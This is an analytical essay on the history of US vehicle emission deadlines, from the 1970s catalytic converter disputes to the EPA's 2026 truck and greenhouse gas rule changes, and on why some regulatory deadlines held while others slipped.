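Companies in the industry were starting to disagree about the other two pollutants. At the 1972 hearings the catalyst maker Engelhard Minerals and Chemicals said that its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles on the road, and that it saw no reason the device would not last 50,000. Ford, which had been developing the converter with Engelhard, objected that the test had used completely lead-free petrol and an oil that left no ash, neither of which drivers would be able to buy in 1975. Later that year Engelhard announced a successful run of 50,000 miles. Ford repeated its objection and added that the test had not followed the EPA's driving cycle.

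These were reasonable criticisms, but by then Ford had signed a contract for Engelhard to supply up to 60% of its converters for model years 1975 to 1977, so it was preparing to rely on a device it was criticising in public.

Engelhard's dispute with Chrysler was more serious. Engelhard officials testified that Chrysler had dropped their company as a supplier, and switched to Universal Oil Products, to punish it for contradicting Chrysler about converters. Chrysler denied this and said it had switched for economic reasons. Ruckelshaus suggested that Chrysler might have perjured itself, but Dexter reports no finding either way. If the allegation was true, the EPA risked losing some of its best evidence about feasibility, because the suppliers who provided it depended on a handful of carmakers for their sales.

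In December 1972 the EPA certified that Honda's new engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter. The engine ignited a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, which lit a much leaner mixture in the rest of the cylinder. The extra air let more of the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide burn before they left the engine. Ford and Chrysler acquired licences to produce it, which made it harder for them to tell Congress that nobody could comply.

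Still, Detroit could not simply adopt the Honda engine. Engineers generally thought it suited only small cars, and its nitrogen oxide emissions remained a problem. In 1975 Honda said it could meet all the statutory limits at once. Dexter is more doubtful and thinks the strictest nitrogen oxides limit might have required extra equipment that severely reduced the engine's performance.

The largest split set General Motors against Ford and Chrysler. Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years, and Chrysler argued that catalytic converters would raise costs without saving fuel or reducing pollution. General Motors testified that converters were ready for its 1975 models and would allow better engine tuning, saving enough fuel to cover their price of about $150.

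The company had good commercial reasons to say so. Its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American manufacturer's, and one observer put its investment in converters at about $215 million. Chrysler was meanwhile developing a "lean-burn" engine that would not need a converter if the nitrogen oxides limit stayed loose. Each company was defending the limits that suited the technology it had chosen. General Motors' support for strict standards did not extend to nitrogen oxides either. In early 1975 its vice president for environmental affairs called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility".

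### The oil embargo and the 1974 act

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States, and carmakers began to argue that pollution controls wasted scarce petrol. *Time for a U-Turn* (Cooke, 2017), a history written for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes advertisements by Chevrolet dealers that promised savings of five billion gallons if the government relaxed the controls. A congressman introduced a bill to remove the controls everywhere except in places with severe air pollution, but it failed.

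The *Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of 1974* was more modest, and most of it concerned switching power plants from oil to coal. For cars, it extended the 1975 interim standards through 1976, which raised the nitrogen oxides limit for 1976 models from 2.0 back to 3.1. It also moved the original limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to 1977 and the nitrogen oxides limit of 0.4 to 1978.

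Ford and Chrysler did not get their freeze, because the interim standards for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were about half the 1974 limits. But Congress also let the EPA suspend the 1977 limits on those two pollutants for one more year. The 1970 act had allowed only one such suspension, and Congress had kept to that rule for about three and a half years. Congress did remove the EPA's power to suspend the nitrogen oxides standard again.

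Cooke attributes the delay to the carmakers' argument about fuel, but Muskie, who managed the bill in the Senate, put more weight on giving companies settled rules to plan around. In the debate of 14 May 1974, he said that "the winter of crisis is behind us" (Congressional Record 1974). He wanted to end any doubt about the 1976 limits so that companies could develop, certify and build those cars. He also warned the EPA against unnecessary changes to its test procedures, for the same reason. Still, there would probably have been no such bill without the embargo.

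The claim that emission controls wasted fuel soon became much weaker. Less than three months after the act became law, General Motors was advertising that its converters improved mileage. According to Cooke, the average fuel economy of GM's fleet rose by about 28% between the 1974 and 1975 models, largely because of the converters.

### Sulfuric acid, March 1975

Carmakers soon asked for the extra year that the 1974 act allowed. According to the Science article that Muskie had printed in the Congressional Record, they really wanted a five-year freeze. President Ford had offered something close to that in January 1975, when he proposed limits of 0.9, 9.0 and 3.1 from 1977 to 1981 if the companies pledged to raise fuel economy by 40% by 1980. A member of Muskie's staff thought this was a poor bargain, because carmakers had already achieved most of the improvement in their 1975 models.

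The same article reported that research by the EPA and the National Academy of Sciences now left little doubt that carmakers could meet the original limits. The new worry was that the converter itself would emit sulfuric acid. In a car without one, the sulfur in petrol leaves the engine as sulfur dioxide, which usually turns into sulfuric acid high in the atmosphere. A converter turns part of it into acid before it leaves the exhaust pipe, so people in the street breathe it as a mist.

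White House papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Auto Emissions (1)* folder show how little officials agreed about the danger. Converters that met California's limits emitted nearly twice as much acid as those used elsewhere. One estimate was that a serious health problem could appear in 1979 if every state adopted California's limits, or as early as 1977 in bad weather. Under the existing national limits, those dates were 1981 and 1979. The acting head of health at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare warned that the hazard "substantially outweighs the potential health benefits" of converters. Transportation officials thought the benefits were greater, and energy and commerce officials wanted about two more model years of study.

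On 5 March 1975 Train kept the interim limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide for 1977 and recommended that Congress keep them through 1979. Removing the sulfur from petrol would have dealt with the acid without delaying the standards, but refiners would have had to invest $2 billion to $4 billion, and the price of a gallon would have risen by one or two cents. Banning converters would also have avoided a delay, but it would have raised fuel use by about 10%.

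According to a memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the critics of this decision were environmentalists, some of the EPA's own staff, and people in the parts of the industry that most wanted to keep using converters. That makes it hard to call the decision a simple surrender to carmakers. The memorandum also said that firm evidence about the acid was at least several months away. Train therefore had some reason to wait a year, but much less reason to recommend a delay through 1979. An EPA researcher was already telling Science that the risk looked exaggerated, and the danger never materialised.

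The decision also left the administration with two conflicting plans before Congress. In May a memorandum from the White House (1975) told Ford that his January proposal was "no longer viable" after Train's announcement. Congress did not act on either plan that year. Without a settled nitrogen oxides limit, companies were reluctant to commit to engines that needed no converter. Chrysler cut the planned number of 1976 cars with its lean-burn engine from 200,000 to 65,000, and some observers suspected that uncertainty about the rules was the main reason.

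### The Volvo that met every limit

In June 1976 California announced that a Volvo had met the strictest limits in the 1970 act, including the one on nitrogen oxides. The car used a three-way converter with an Engelhard catalyst, a Bosch oxygen sensor, and fuel injection to control the mixture of air and petrol. The emissions figures are averages for four test cars, adjusted for wear over 50,000 miles.

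| | Volvo (grams per mile) | Original federal limit (grams per mile) |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Carbon monoxide | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The test cars averaged 21.6 miles per gallon, more than Volvo's dirtier 1976 models sold outside California. The converter removed nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, so Volvo could take out the older controls that had made the engine less efficient. Until then, carmakers could argue that they could not control nitrogen oxides without wasting fuel.

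Congress was debating at the time whether to delay the 1978 limits until 1985 and perhaps drop the control of nitrogen oxides altogether. Carmakers were furious at the publicity. Ford's chief of car engineering called California's statement "half a press release", and others in the industry blamed Governor Jerry Brown's presidential ambitions. There were also technical objections:

- California's test procedure was less demanding than the EPA's.
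- The oxygen sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, whereas federal rules required major emissions equipment to last 50,000.
- The catalyst used about one part of rhodium to five of platinum. Mines produce the two metals together, and rhodium would soon run out at that ratio.
- Volvo had tested a four-cylinder engine, and the system might not work well on a six-cylinder one.
- Fuel injection cost about $150 more than a carburettor.

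The objection about the test procedure mattered most for carbon monoxide, because a result about a fifth higher would have failed. The car's nitrogen oxide emissions were well under the limit. Several of the other problems proved manageable. Ford fitted a three-way system with an electronically controlled carburettor to some 1978 cars in California. Buick adapted the three-way system to a six-cylinder engine in 1978. The EPA apparently accepted the replaceable sensor, which cost $10 to $15. Metal supply remained a concern, although California argued that a converter could work with the metals in the ratio found in nature.

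Even so, a successful test by one small manufacturer did not prove that the whole industry could comply in 1978. California's regulators did not think it did, and they recommended phasing in the standards, with the full limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides in 1981. Volvo itself planned to sell only 10,000 cars with the system in the first year.

### Why Congress gave way in 1977

The carmakers designed their 1978 models to meet the 1977 limits, betting that Congress would change the law rather than let the EPA stop them from selling cars. Muskie had anticipated this in 1976, when he described the industry's attitude as "Congress would not dare hold us accountable". The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-95* (1977) became law on 7 August 1977, about when production of the 1978 models had to begin. By then, enforcing the existing limits would have meant stopping production.

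Fuel economy was another reason to relax the schedule. In December 1975 Congress had required carmakers to nearly double the average mileage of their new cars by 1985, and the White House worried that keeping the 1978 emission limits would make that target harder to meet. A National Academy of Sciences panel had concluded that carmakers could improve mileage and emissions at once, and the Volvo test supported that conclusion. But most American cars had larger engines than the Volvo and no three-way converter.

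The new act required the original hydrocarbon limit in 1980 and the original carbon monoxide limit in 1981. The EPA could let particular models emit up to 7.0 grams of carbon monoxide in 1981 and 1982, on conditions much like those for the old one-year suspension, if it also found that public health did not require the stricter limit in those years. In judging whether technology was available, the agency now had to consider cost, fuel economy and how well the car drove, which gave companies more grounds for seeking a waiver. Because of these waivers, *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, by MECA, a trade association of converter suppliers, gives 1983 as the final date for carbon monoxide.

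For nitrogen oxides, Congress set a limit of 1.0 starting in 1981, which required a cut of about 75% instead of the 90% required by the original limit of 0.4. Other provisions of the act suggest that Congress doubted both the need for 0.4 and the industry's ability to reach it, though the act states no reason for the change. One required the EPA to report by July 1980 on the health benefits, cost and feasibility of the stricter limit.

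Congress kept the 90% cut as a "research objective". Every manufacturer with at least 0.5% of American car sales had to build and regularly demonstrate vehicles that achieved it, starting no later than model year 1979. These demonstrations made it harder for a company to claim it did not know how to meet the limit, though they did not reduce pollution on the road.

The outcome lay between California's proposal and what the industry wanted. Cooke notes that Congress rejected a weaker bill in favour of Muskie's. Muskie complained about the general direction: "every time we give way to the industry they move for more relaxation".

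### Failure of nerve, or a necessary repair?

Cooke treats the whole series of extensions as a victory for carmakers' delaying tactics, and a good deal of evidence supports this view. The reasons for delay kept changing, from technology to the oil embargo, then sulfuric acid, then fuel economy, while the companies kept asking for looser limits. Some of the reasons were discredited soon after they had helped win a delay. Schoenbrod, who had worked to enforce the Clean Air Act as an environmental lawyer, makes a broader criticism of it in *Goals Statutes or Rules Statutes* (1982). He argues that the act could force new technology only if firms believed the threat to shut them down, and that governments repeatedly granted relief instead of carrying out that threat.

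The delays also made air pollution somewhat worse. Over 50,000 miles, a car emitting at the interim limits would release about 55 kilograms more hydrocarbons and 580 kilograms more carbon monoxide than one emitting at the original limits. The extra pollution lasted as long as those cars stayed on the road. Cities still had to meet their own clean-air deadlines, and New York's environmental chief complained in 1975 of a "double standard". In 1977 Congress gave cities more time too. The magazine Resources reported that the cities' deadline moved from 1975–76 to the end of 1982, with possible waivers until the end of 1987 for carbon monoxide and smog.

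But the interim standards achieved most of the reduction the original ones would have. They cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 83% from the level of an uncontrolled car, compared with about 95% under the original limits. They were strict enough that manufacturers put converters on most 1975 models. If Congress had frozen the 1974 limits, as Ford and Chrysler wanted, the delay would have done much more damage.

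For nitrogen oxides, waiting may have led to better technology. In early 1975 the only device that seemed likely to meet the limit of 0.4 grams per mile was a pair of catalysts in series, the first for nitrogen oxides and the second for the other pollutants. It needed a fuel-rich mixture, which wasted petrol. Enforcing the limit in 1976 could have committed the industry to that system just before Volvo showed that a single three-way converter could do better.

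Delay alone would not have produced the three-way converter, though. Researchers at Columbia, MIT and Harvard had recommended postponing the final standards so that carmakers could develop alternatives to the conventional engine, but no alternative replaced it. Volvo introduced its system in California, where the 1977 limits were much stricter than the federal ones, because it needed to defend its American sales. Dexter thinks that without foreign competitors, perhaps nobody would have shown that the system was practical for mass production.

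The case for repair is therefore strongest for nitrogen oxides in 1973 and 1974, when no carmaker had a good way to meet the limit. It is weaker for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide after 1975, when the technology was much better and arguments for delay relied increasingly on fuel economy and uncertain side effects. By 1977 the earlier extensions had also changed how companies prepared. Carmakers had hurried to get ready for converters after the EPA refused a delay in 1972, but five years later they designed cars that would have been illegal to sell and waited for Congress to change the law.

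## 1977 to 2026: which later deadlines held, and why

While carmakers were winning extensions of the exhaust limits, they were also fighting an order to fit airbags. In 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the new federal agency for car safety, required cars to protect even unbelted occupants in a crash, by July 1973 in front seats and by July 1974 in every seat. The exhaust limits arrived five or six years late, one of them in a weaker form, while airbags did not become compulsory for nearly twenty years. The same companies faced both orders at the same time, so comparing the two is a good first step toward finding what makes a deadline hold.

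### Airbags and exhaust limits

General Motors had a working airbag by the first deadline. According to Lee and colleagues, it put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets for a field test in model year 1973, ordered 100,000 sets of crash sensors and offered airbags as an option on some 1974 cars. It had sold only about 10,000 by 1976, and it gave up. Ford preferred an interlock, which kept the car from starting until the occupants had buckled up, and in October 1971 NHTSA agreed to accept it instead of an airbag. Drivers hated the interlock, and Congress ended it in 1974. NHTSA kept moving the deadline for automatic protection and cancelled the requirement in 1981. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not given adequate reasons for the cancellation.

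Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to politics and the way each agency worked, rather than to the complexity or cost of the two technologies. The EPA needed an Act of Congress for any long delay, while NHTSA could change its own dates. A carmaker that wanted several more years to meet the exhaust standards therefore had to win over both houses of Congress and the president, whereas to delay airbags it had to persuade one agency, whose leadership changed with each administration.

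The exhaust record fits this argument fairly well. Each suspension the EPA granted lasted one year, and the only longer delay came from Congress in 1977. Congressional control therefore made long delays harder to get but did not rule them out.

Courts also help explain the difference. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst trace NHTSA's retreat from forcing technology to "devastating losses" when companies challenged its rules before they took effect. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely turned to recalling defective vehicles. Congress had written the exhaust limits into the statute, so carmakers could ask judges for the one-year suspension but not to throw out the limits. NHTSA had written its own standard, so a court could send the whole standard back to the agency.

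Deadlines for cities are another case in which an agency controlled the date. In 1990 Congress rewrote the rules for places that missed the national air quality standards. Moore's *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* explains that a city that missed its new date received another up to five years away. The EPA could extend that to ten years, and nothing limited how often this could happen. The length of the extension depended partly on which pollution controls were available and feasible. Moore, a former Senate committee lawyer, concludes that deadlines had "ceased to exist".

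*Lessons from the Clean Air Act* (Carlson and Burtraw, 2019) reports that average carbon monoxide levels had fallen by 86% and ozone by 32% over the life of the act. But much of that improvement came from cleaner vehicles and factories, which had their own emission limits.

### What the patents show

Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat each technology as a black box. A converter was on sale in 1975 and an airbag in 1973, but that does not show that the two were equally easy to perfect, especially when carmakers had to work with outside suppliers to develop them.

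To look inside the box, they counted patents. They searched US records by keyword and by patent class, read the abstracts to discard irrelevant results, and dated each patent by its application. That left 2,108 patents on emission controls and 6,357 on car safety for the years 1968 to 1998. In simplified form, their model was

expected patents in year t = exp(β₀ + β₁ log Cₜ₋₁ + β₂Aₜ + μₜ).

C is the estimated cost of the equipment that the rules required, used as a proxy for their strictness. A is the number of car patents of all kinds, included so that a general boom in car research is not mistaken for an effect of regulation. The term μ captures other effects specific to the year. If β₁ is positive, companies patented more after the rules became more expensive to meet.

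The cost of safety rules predicted safety patents, with a clear effect for airbags and none for seat belts. The cost of emission rules had no significant effect on emission-control patents. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the 1980s, when Congress added no stricter limits, because a single average across three decades could hide what happened in the other two. Their year effects support this explanation, since emission patents were unusually high in the 1970s and 1990s. These patents rose until 1976 or 1977, fell, rose again until 1992 or 1993, and fell again. Each peak came shortly before new limits took effect.

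This is suggestive, but a year effect reflects everything that happened in that year, including the oil crisis and the fuel economy law of 1975. The cost figure was also the same for every company in a given year, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the year itself. The first peak coincided with the relaxation of the limits in 1977, which may also explain it, since companies had less reason to hurry afterward.

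The study does not measure how hard either technology was, so it cannot settle the argument with Gerard and Lave. Its finding that the airbag order stimulated invention, even while failing to put airbags into cars, helps their case. A weak deadline may be enough to start research but not to make a company retool its factories.

After allowing for foreign firms' patents, American firms' emission patents were also unusually high from 1970 to 1974, when the original deadlines were most threatening. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, likewise found that strict limits made American firms more innovative than their foreign rivals only early in the programme. After that, engineers had other reasons to continue. Equitable Growth (2016), the think tank that published Johnson's history, describes how work on emissions "gained a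 life of its own" in the 1980s and 1990s as computers took over the control of combustion.

### Forecasts that survive in court

In 1973 the D.C. Circuit rejected the EPA's forecast of what catalytic converters could do. In 1981 it upheld the agency's forecast about a device that was further from production. The EPA had limited soot from diesel cars to 0.6 grams per mile for model year 1982 and 0.2 for 1985. The stricter limit depended on a trap-oxidiser, a filter that catches soot and burns it off, and nobody had yet made one that lasted. General Motors said the limit was unachievable, while the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, said the rules were too lenient.

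In *NRDC v. EPA* (1981) the court ruled against both. It held that an agency may base a limit on technology that does not yet exist if it does the following:

- answers any theoretical objections to the technology
- identifies the main steps needed to perfect it
- gives plausible reasons for believing that companies can complete each step in the time available

An engineer can satisfy this test with a development plan. In 1973 the EPA had needed a reliable prediction of emissions at 50,000 miles. The judges allowed the looser test mainly because the companies did not have to commit to production for years. If the forecast proved wrong, the EPA could correct it before anyone had to close a factory, so a mistake would do much less harm than in 1973.

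The ruling made ambitious limits easier to defend, but the same reasoning gives the agency grounds to move the date when development goes badly. The EPA did so in 1984, when it postponed the 0.2 limit from 1985 to 1987. The case therefore protects a deadline from companies that say the technology is impossible, but not from a regulator who changes course.

### Certification, recall and the engines that cheated

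A lawful limit still needs enforcement. The EPA can use certification, fines for each vehicle, and recalls. If a substantial number of properly maintained cars exceed the limits during their useful life, the EPA can require the manufacturer to repair them at its own expense. The government can settle for less than the maximum fine.

The smaller penalties have had more practical effect than the largest one. In 1973 Ford paid $7 million because its staff had secretly serviced cars during certification tests. That was far less than the billions the law allowed, but the government could collect it without closing a factory. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2004), in *Regulating by Litigation*, point out that by then the EPA had never used its power to shut down the car industry.

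A weakness of certification is that a company can design for the test. In the 1990s the leading makers of heavy truck engines did this on a large scale. Their engines met the deadline in the official test, which consisted mostly of changing speeds and loads. But when a truck settled into steady highway driving, the engine's computer switched to settings that saved fuel and produced far more nitrogen oxides.

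In 1998 the manufacturers signed a settlement that Morriss and colleagues value at $1 billion. Most of the companies agreed to meet the 2004 limits by October 2002, about fifteen months early, which is a rare case of a deadline being moved to an earlier date. The new date was also unusually firm, because it was part of a court-approved decree that neither the companies nor a new EPA Administrator could change alone.

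Morriss and colleagues object that the EPA used a lawsuit to make rules that should have gone through public notice and comment. Caterpillar, one of the engine makers that settled, helped pay for their work, but the objection has some merit because truck buyers and smaller firms took no part in the negotiations. However, the companies were negotiating because the government had caught them evading the public rules.

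Volkswagen used a similar trick in its diesel cars until regulators exposed it in 2015. Regulators have responded by measuring more of what happens on the road. The EPA's 2023 rule for trucks covers idling and slow driving, and it makes the largest engines stay within the limits for about 50% more miles. By contrast, according to Moore, Congress in 1990 required carmakers to certify cars for 100,000 miles but limited recall testing to 75,000, so a car could break the standard late in its certified life without risking a recall.

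### Phasing in by share of sales

The 1970 act required every new car to comply on the same day. In 1990 Congress instead phased in new limits, called Tier I, which applied to 40% of each company's cars in model year 1994, 80% in 1995 and all of them in 1996. A company could start with its easiest models and learn from them. If it fell short, the government could penalise the shortfall without stopping all its sales, which made the threat of enforcement more credible.

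The Tier I dates held, but they were not a severe test. Moore complains that Congress essentially copied California's existing programme on a later schedule and so abandoned technology-forcing. Carmakers had little basis for calling the limits impossible when they were already preparing to sell cars that met them in California.

Moore was also sceptical of Tier II, a further 50% cut due after 2003, because the EPA could drop it if it found the cut unnecessary, infeasible or not cost-effective. But the EPA adopted Tier II standards in 1999 and phased them in between 2004 and 2009. It probably helped that the stricter limit was the default and the agency had to justify dropping it.

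In 1984 NHTSA revived its mandate with a phase-in, requiring airbags or self-fastening belts in 10% of 1987 cars, rising to all cars in 1990. Chrysler made airbags standard on its American-built cars in 1988, and Ford started installing them in 1989. The policy analyst John Graham, whom Lee and colleagues cite, thinks carmakers were mostly responding to buyers who had begun to value safety. The patent results of Lee and colleagues suggest that regulation also mattered, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

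### A price for falling short

Even with a phase-in, a company may still be unable to meet its share. For trucks and other heavy vehicles, Congress provided for this in 1977 by letting a manufacturer whose engine misses a new limit pay a nonconformance penalty and keep selling it. EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) explains that Congress wanted to keep "technological laggards" in business without giving them an advantage over companies that had complied.

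The EPA may offer the penalty only if the standard is new or has become harder to meet, if meeting it takes substantial work, and if some manufacturer is likely to miss it for technological rather than financial reasons. The engine's emissions must also stay below an upper limit, usually the previous standard, so the option slows progress without letting pollution return to older levels.

The size of the penalty comes from the money that the laggard saves. eCFR's *Calculation and payment of penalty*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, defines the terms. Let S be the standard, L the engine's tested emissions and U the upper limit. Let A be the average cost of complying, B the cost for manufacturers near the expensive end of the range (the 90th percentile), and m the average cost of removing the last unit of pollution. F is a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.3. For an engine just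 above the standard, the first-year penalty is

F × m × (L − S).

This applies until the penalty equals A, which happens at an emission level X = S + A/(F × m). Above that level the penalty rises more slowly, until it reaches B at the upper limit:

A + (B − A) × (L − X)/(U − X).

J. J. Keller's *Emission standards for which nonconformance penalties are available* (2025) gives the values for the smallest class of heavy diesel engine in 1991. The nitrogen oxides standard was 5.0 grams per horsepower-hour, a measure of pollution per unit of work. A was $830, B was $946, m was $1,167 per gram and F was 1.2. The penalty would be $420 for an engine at 5.3 grams and the full $946 for one at 6.0 grams, the previous standard. The penalty rises fastest just above the standard, so a company that has almost complied still saves money by complying fully.

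The penalty goes up each year with inflation, and by more if manufacturers used it the year before. A company that later produces a complying engine can recover part of what it paid towards engineering and development. It gets back 90% of that part if it succeeds in the first year, 39% in the fifth, and nothing from the eighth year on. This gives a company already paying the penalty a reason to catch up.

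A fee that is too low would weaken the incentive to comply. Under the 1990 amendments, some polluters in the smoggiest cities could face a charge of $5,000 per ton of excess emissions. Moore notes that controls in Los Angeles could cost as much as $39,100 per ton, so for some companies it would be cheaper to pay the charge than to comply.

Since 1985, the EPA has set penalties for particular truck standards in six rounds, letting manufacturers pay to keep selling engines that miss the standard. The 2002 round covered the limits that the diesel settlement had brought forward, and Caterpillar paid penalties on engines that did not meet them by October. Without that option, the government would have had to stop those sales or move the date for everyone.

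In 2012 the EPA let manufacturers pay a penalty to sell engines that missed the standard. It did this to help Navistar, which had bet on a different technology from its rivals and was running out of emission credits. The rivals had spent heavily to meet the standard on time, and they sued because they thought the penalty was too low. The D.C. Circuit struck down the EPA's interim rule because the agency had skipped public comment, and the final rule roughly doubled the maximum penalty. By then Navistar had decided to adopt its rivals' technology. The standard stayed in force for everyone else, which is a better result than for car limits in the 1970s. But the dispute shows that the size of the penalty matters a great deal, and that companies that comply on time will fight a penalty they consider unfairly low.

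### California goes first

California's power to set stricter limits, with the EPA's permission, also supports national deadlines. The state can try a standard in a large market before the rest of the country has to meet it. Other states may then adopt California's limits but may not set their own. By the 1990s this threatened carmakers, because several northeastern states were adopting California's rules while the rest of the country kept weaker ones.

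The EPA itself had little to threaten carmakers with, because the 1990 amendments barred it from tightening the main car limits before model year 2004. So it offered them the National Low Emission Vehicle programme. Carmakers could volunteer to meet limits stricter than Tier I, but once they signed up, those limits bound them like any other federal rule. In return, the EPA promised stable rules and brought federal requirements closer to California's, so that companies would not have to design for two sets of standards. Lee and colleagues report that the programme ran through 2003, when Tier II replaced it.

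The carmakers accepted because they valued a predictable rule and because the alternative was a patchwork of state programmes. A regulator that could offer only stability would have had less leverage. The bargain also depended on technology that California had already pushed into production.

California's most ambitious rule did much worse. In 1990 the state required that 2% of the cars the largest carmakers sold there in 1998 produce no exhaust emissions, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, and the batteries of the time were heavy, expensive and short-range. In 1996 the state dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and settled for demonstration fleets. It kept the 10% target for 2003 but later let companies meet much of it with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. After carmakers sued, it delayed the requirement again.

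Catalytic converters already worked in the laboratory when Congress set its dates, but the zero-emission mandate depended on a better battery, which carmakers could not be sure of producing by any particular year. The mandate also allowed no partial success at first, since a car either had an exhaust or did not. Although the deadline did not hold, Lee and colleagues credit the mandate with stimulating work on electric cars and hybrids. California returned to the idea in 2022 with a rule that would require 35% of new cars in model year 2026 to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid, rising to 100% in 2035.

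### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In 2019 Carlson and Burtraw expected the Clean Air Act to keep moving forward even under a hostile administration, because statutory deadlines, citizen lawsuits and the role of the states would protect it. Since 2025 Congress and the EPA have weakened several vehicle rules, but few of the changes moved a deadline.

| Rule | What the government did | Position by early December 2026 |
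|---|---|---|
| California's 2022 zero-emission car rule | Congress cancelled the federal waiver in June 2025 | EPA planning in May 2026 treated the waiver as blocked |
| Fines for missing fuel economy standards | Congress cut the fine to zero in July 2025 | Zero under the 2025 law |
| Federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles | The EPA repealed them in February 2026 | Repealed, with a court challenge undecided |
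| Phase-in of Tier 4, the latest federal car limits | The EPA proposed a new schedule in May 2026 | Proposed in May |
| Nitrogen oxides rules for 2027 trucks | The EPA proposed penalties and weaker compliance rules in July 2026 | Final rule still awaited in mid-November |

Congress canceled California's waiver using a law that lets it overturn recent agency rules by a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. The law also stops the agency from issuing a similar rule unless Congress passes new legislation. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that a waiver is not a rule and that Congress had misused the procedure. Gerard and Lave thought exhaust deadlines were credible because only Congress could grant long delays, but that protects a deadline only while no majority in Congress wants to abolish it.

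The effects spread to other rules. The EPA's proposed *Revision of Tier 4 Criteria Pollutant Standards, Part 1* (2026) would change the phase-in schedule for the newest limits on conventional car pollutants and delay new test procedures until model year 2029. According to PolicyRisk, a service that tracks regulation, the EPA cited the blocked waiver as one reason to expect fewer electric cars.

Congress left the fuel economy standards in place but cut the fine for missing them to zero. In the simple model of a credible deadline, a company that cares only about the fine now loses nothing by being unready, so it has no reason to prepare.

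The greenhouse gas repeal went further. In 2009 the EPA had found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and its limits for vehicles depended on that finding. On 12 February 2026 it withdrew both the finding and the limits. The Federal Register (2026) published the rule on 18 February, and a coalition of health and environmental groups challenged it in the D.C. Circuit the same day. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation, complained in August that the court had not yet set a timetable for arguments on the merits. The court had still not issued a final decision in early December, according to Johansson's *GHG Standards Repeal* (2026).

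Carlson and Burtraw were right that citizens would sue, but a suit that takes years has little effect on what a company decides to build now. The greenhouse gas limits were also the EPA's own rules, and the statute contained no numbers or dates for them. The agency could repeal them without asking Congress, as NHTSA had done with automatic crash protection in 1981.

The truck rule most closely resembles the disputes of the 1970s. The 2023 standard cuts nitrogen oxides from 200 to 35 milligrams per horsepower-hour in model year 2027. In July 2026, less than six months before 2027, the EPA proposed to keep that limit and date but let manufacturers pay penalties for engines that exceed the limit. FleetOwner's *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* puts the proposed penalty for each of the largest engines at $5,000 if it emits 90 milligrams and just under $7,000 at 200, the old standard. The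 maximum for medium engines would be about $4,300, according to DieselNet, a technical reference site.

The agency also wants to reverse or delay the longer warranty and useful-life requirements, and to stop engines from losing power when they run out of exhaust fluid. The catalyst uses this fluid to break down nitrogen oxides, and the loss of power makes drivers refill the tank. The EPA says its proposal would save $12 billion and keep nearly 90% of the reduction in nitrogen oxides.

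In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), eight environmental groups reply that the unchanged number is misleading. They calculate that if only 2% of heavy trucks ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 could be up to 38% higher. The 2% is an assumption, and nobody knows how many drivers would let the tank run dry. But the groups say the EPA made no estimate of its own, which leaves its 90% figure open to doubt. The law firm Van Ness Feldman, in *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules* (2026), sees a pattern of paying less attention to emissions in actual use, the gap diesel makers exploited in the 1990s.

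The case for penalties is also weaker than it was in 2002 or 2012. The EPA's analysis lists five manufacturers (Cummins, Detroit Diesel, International, PACCAR and Volvo) that have announced engines emitting 50 milligrams or less. Some of those engines may still emit more than 35 milligrams or may not cover a company's full range, so a manufacturer could still lag behind. But much of the industry had evidently prepared for the deadline.

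The proposed penalty may favour manufacturers that keep the old technology. The EPA based it on the cost of a system with two catalysts and a mechanism that shuts off some cylinders, but Cummins and PACCAR chose an electric heater with one catalyst. For medium engines, the EPA puts the average cost of complying at $3,683 with the first system and $4,341 with the heater. If the higher figure is closer to what Cummins pays, a rival that keeps the old technology and pays the penalty could spend several hundred dollars less per engine. The EPA has asked for comment on using the higher figure, though it has only one public source for the heater's cost.

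The final rule was still pending on 16 November, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026). Eight days later, FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026) described the engine makers as divided over how to proceed and some of the new engines as possibly only weeks from production.

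## How often claims of infeasibility have been strategic

Regulators can seldom check a firm's claim that a standard is impossible to meet, because the firm holds most of the evidence. Nobody has measured how often firms make such claims to win delay when they could comply, or when they have held back the work needed to comply. The best evidence comes from carmakers' files from the 1960s, which prosecutors obtained by subpoena, and from economists' comparisons of forecast and actual costs. In some cases, firms were right that they could not meet the standard.

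### Four explanations for the same statement

The words "we cannot meet this date" can have four explanations, and each leaves different evidence behind.

| Explanation | What the firm is doing | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Known falsehood | It can meet the date and knows it | Internal schedules earlier than the public date, or orders for the necessary tools |
| Held-back work | It cannot meet the date because it chose not to prepare | Small research budgets, neglected inventions, agreements not to move first |
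| Honest error | It believes the claim and is wrong | Private forecasts that match the public ones, and outsiders who make the same mistake |
| Correct claim | It is right that nobody can do it in time | Failure by firms that tried hard and would have profited from success |

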